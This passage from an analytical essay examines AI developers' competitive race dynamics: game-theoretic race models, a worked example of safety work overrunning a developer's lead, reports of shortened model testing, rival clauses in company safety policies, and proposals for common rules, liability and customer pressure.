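or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It also falls when *µ* is small, because skill then counts for little and a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions.

If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping enough precautions to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With the same lead and half the enmity, it chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

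In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability and chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when *µ* is 2, meaning that capability can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
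|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information can increase the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind has more reason to gamble than one that doesn't know how it compares. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

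In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had been careful. A rule that forced every team to be fully safe would therefore produce the same winner without the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements of this kind, along with joint projects and steps to build trust.

The model is very simple. Teams choose once, there is a single prize, and no court or customer punishes a careless winner. For forecasting, the important simplification is that every team knows exactly how far a given amount of safety will set it back in the race. They cut corners even with this knowledge, so better estimates alone would not stop them.

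### When safety looks cheap

Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and colleagues later modelled developers that choose how much to invest in safety and in performance. They found that making safety cheaper doesn't always make AI safer, because a developer may respond by building a more powerful system. Suppose a new technique halves the risk for a given level of performance, and risk rises in proportion to performance. A developer that then triples performance ends up with one and a half times the original risk.

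A mistaken belief that safety is cheap could be worse. The developer would choose the more powerful system because it expected to make it safe at low cost. By the time it learned the real cost, it would already have built the riskier system.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) identify five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate instead of cutting corners: trust that others will cooperate, large gains if everyone does, large losses if nobody does, little to lose from being careful alone, and little to gain from exploiting a careful rival. The invented payoffs below show how these conditions work together. Each number is what one developer gets.

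| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Developer rushes | 2 | 1 |

A developer does better by being careful if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will be careful too. Now suppose that careful work turns out to lower the developer's payoff by a further 0.5, whatever the rival does. The payoffs in the top row become 2.5 and −0.5, and the developer needs to be more than 75% confident. A developer that was 60% confident that its rival would be careful would have joined the agreement based on the original payoffs, but would break it once it learned the new ones.

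Underestimating the cost of safety could therefore undermine agreements between developers as well as schedules. An accurate estimate might make an agreement harder to reach but easier to keep. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting other mistaken beliefs, such as that developers can safely ignore safety risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. Those corrections would make cooperation easier, but correcting a low cost estimate could make it easier or harder.

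### Twelve weeks ahead

None of these models includes a developer that misjudges how long its own safety work will take. A simple invented example extends the race model to show what such a mistake could do.

Suppose a developer has finished a model and expects a 12-week lead before its closest rival launches. It plans eight weeks of safety work, leaving four to spare, but the work actually takes 16 weeks. If the developer refuses to be overtaken, it stops after 12 weeks with a quarter of the work undone. In general, the undone share is 1 − (lead ÷ time needed). If the lead is longer than the time needed, the share is zero.

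| Time the work really needs | Undone with a 4-week lead | Undone with a 12-week lead | Undone with a 20-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks, as planned | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 weeks | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 24 weeks | 83% | 50% | 17% |

A developer with a four-week lead cuts corners even if it correctly estimates that safety work will take eight weeks. If its lead is 20 weeks, it can take two and a half times as long as planned and still finish within that lead.

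If the developer with the 12-week lead had known the true figure, it could have started the work four weeks earlier, while the model was still in training. It could also have hired a third more people, if they could divide the work, though some tests have to wait for earlier fixes. Or it could have announced a later date before customers and investors began to count on the first one, which would have made coming second less painful. By week eight, when the overrun becomes obvious, most of these options are gone.

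Under the assumptions used for the refund agent's schedule, with a median overrun ratio of 1.3, work planned for eight weeks has about a 38% chance of taking more than 12. If the median is 2, as in several cases of unfamiliar safety work, the chance is about 74%.

The missing quarter may also matter more than its size suggests, because teams usually find problems before they fix them, as Microsoft's engineers did during the Windows security push. A team that stops early may have found many flaws but fixed few of them.

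Overestimates can also do harm. If a developer with the same 12-week lead thinks it needs 40 weeks, it may decide that serious safety work is hopeless and do almost none, even though 12 weeks would have covered three-quarters of what it needed.

### The hiding hand

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that low estimates can be useful because they get worthwhile projects started. He had studied eleven development projects financed by the World Bank, including a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The nearby bamboo it depended on flowered and died soon after the mill opened. Its managers found bamboo elsewhere, started looking for other plants to use, and kept the mill going. Hirschman thought planners underestimate their own ingenuity as well as the difficulties ahead. If they foresaw only the difficulties, they would wrongly give up, so he thought it helps if a "hiding hand" conceals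 them.

Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's idea in 2016 on 2,062 projects. If Hirschman was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecast by more than costs do, but in nearly four-fifths of the projects they did not. The average project cost more than planned and delivered fewer benefits. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded that the hiding hand usually conceals bad projects. The management researcher Lavagnon Ika replied that the test misrepresents Hirschman's argument, partly because Hirschman cared about benefits that nobody had planned.

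The test can count a project against Hirschman even if it was worth building. Suppose a project is expected to cost $100 million and bring benefits of $200 million, but it costs $140 million and brings $180 million. This example doesn't support Hirschman either, because a planner with the correct figures would have approved the project anyway. His argument depends on projects that turned out well but that an honest estimate would have stopped, and Flyvbjerg's results suggest that planners can't count on getting such a project.

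Underestimating the work may have helped with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, because Microsoft might have refused the project if it had known how long it would take. But that project was meant to make a product already in use safer. When a company underestimates the safety work for a new AI agent, it may start building the agent as well, and if it can't solve the safety problems, some of the losses fall on people who had no say in the decision.

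### Shortened testing at OpenAI

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models from months to days. Eight people familiar with the process described the change, and some blamed competition. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

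OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Fewer days don't necessarily mean less testing, because automation can shorten some tests. Anthropic's automated red-teaming showed this in 2026, on a task where a program could check whether an attack had worked. That result doesn't show that OpenAI's tests in 2025 could find in a week what had taken people two months.

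The pressure is easier to see in an earlier case. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In both cases, the evidence comes mostly from unnamed people, and neither report gives the company's original estimate of how long the tests would take.

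The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What developers promise to do about rivals

Some safety policies explicitly let a developer's precautions depend on what its competitors do. If a rival releases a system with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

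The clause makes some sense, because strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But OpenAI itself makes most of the judgements involved, and if several developers adopted such clauses, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was replacing the framework, so later versions may treat rivals differently.

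Underestimates make a clause like this more likely to matter. In the 12-week example, a developer that finishes in eight weeks launches before its rival, so the rival's launch can't affect the developer's requirements. If the work takes 16 weeks, the rival launches first. If the rival's safeguards are weak, the developer could then have grounds to ease its own safeguards with four weeks of work left.

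In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's promises about "highly capable" models depend on its competitors' progress and safety. These models are roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that coincide with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can already make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

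The first promise is much like the 12-week example, because it ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If the safety work takes longer than the lead lasts, the promise expires before the work is finished. None of the three promises requires a delay when the race is close and some rivals are careless, the situation that is most dangerous in the race model. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

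Anthropic explains the gap as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In February 2026, it dropped its older commitment to pause for this reason. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going. As a partial check, the policy requires approval from Anthropic's board and from the trust that helps oversee the company whenever arguments about competitors play a major part in a decision to proceed.

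### Developers ask for common rules

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. On 9 September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) set out OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

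Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that developers first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries then agree on standards and limits, and that governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

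Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of SpaceX and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's general direction within nine hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he argued, their appeal would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. Under the race model, this test seems unfair, because a developer could sincerely want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do it alone. Sacks's suspicion has some basis, though, since a general slowdown could help Anthropic stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive the race but points out that Anthropic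 is currently winning it and preparing to sell shares.

AI safety agreements have so far been mostly voluntary. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

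Developers kept calling for more rules and standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, its starting point for shared standards.

### Would rules, liability or customers remove the pressure?

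Common rules would help most directly with a bad estimate. Suppose the law requires a developer and its rival to finish the same safety work before launch, and the work takes 16 weeks instead of the expected eight. The developer finishes its model in week 0 and launches in week 16. The rival finishes its model in week 12 and launches in week 28. The developer keeps its 12-week lead however wrong the estimate was, so it has much less reason to stop the safety work early.

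This works only if the rule specifies what the tests must show. If lawmakers believed the original estimate and required eight weeks of testing, they would turn the mistake into law. Specifying the result is harder for AI agents than for aircraft software, because nobody has agreed on which tests a safe agent must pass.

The rule must also cover every serious rival. Amodei acknowledges that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, so an American rule could recreate the 12-week problem between countries. If American companies were a year ahead and the safety work needed 18 months, a third of it would be unfinished when China caught up, unless China agreed to similar limits or the companies worked faster.

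Liability makes a developer pay for some of the harm it causes. Suppose that skipping the last four weeks of safety work earns a company $400,000 and raises the chance of a $50 million accident by one percentage point. The expected harm is $500,000, so a company that would have to pay for all of it should finish the work. But a company with only $20 million can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is $200,000 and it gains by launching early. The effect of liability also depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. If a company that could pay the full $50 million thinks the added chance is 0.5 points instead of one, it expects to lose only $250,000 and still has a reason to launch early.

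Customers can demand safety when they bear the losses and can see them. A retailer will notice if its refund agent pays people twice, and it can require particular tests in its contract with the developer. It is much less likely to notice a one-in-a-million failure before signing, or to pay for protecting people outside the contract. Customers also want new features quickly, which can add to the pressure to cut corners.

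Amodei reports that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, those companies become more interested in it. He has sometimes seen customers have the same influence, and he calls this a "race to the top." It probably works best for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing a risk report, and less well for internal ones, such as completing the last four weeks of a test. Amodei also runs a company that benefits from being known for safety, which may bias his account.

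### Bad estimates or plain incentives?

Suppose the developer in the 12-week example launches with a quarter of its safety work undone. At least three different histories could have led to that result:

| What happened inside the company | Weeks thought necessary | Weeks planned | Weeks done | Weeks really needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest underestimate | 8 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Low figure given on purpose | 16 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
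| Accurate plan, cut short to beat a rival | 16 | 16 | 12 | 16 |

Outsiders usually learn, at best, how many weeks the company spent on safety work. They would also need the original plan to tell whether the company honestly underestimated the work or cut an accurate plan short. If the estimate was low, they would need to know what the planners believed at the time to tell whether it was deliberate, and even the company's own records may not show that.

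Incentives or automation explain the reports about OpenAI better than honest underestimates do. A team that underestimates its work usually runs past its schedule, as the thesis students and the nuclear builders did, and doesn't normally shorten its schedule from months to days over several generations of models. In the GPT-4o case, the company apparently set the launch date first and then fit the tests into the time before it. That date could have looked reasonable to someone who underestimated how long the tests needed, but nothing in the reporting shows that anyone did.

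Some evidence also suggests that developers don't always cut corners when safety work grows. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 delayed its research, and Altman put off a sale of shares partly because safety work was unfinished. Both decisions came after a public incident and under threat of legislation, so they don't show how OpenAI would handle an overrun that outsiders didn't know about.

Laboratory games offer little evidence on this question. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play simplified AI races and found that different models responded differently to risk, opponents and being ahead or behind. The paper describes its results as exploratory, and unlike companies, the models had no investors or launch dates.

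A better test would compare safety work on products with close rivals against similar work on products without them. The refund agent belongs in the second group if the retailer built it only for its own use. If both groups overran their plans by similar amounts, but only the first launched with tests unfinished, competition would be leading companies to skip safety work when ordinary forecasts proved too low. If the first group also had shorter plans from the start, companies would probably be cutting corners before any overrun occurred.
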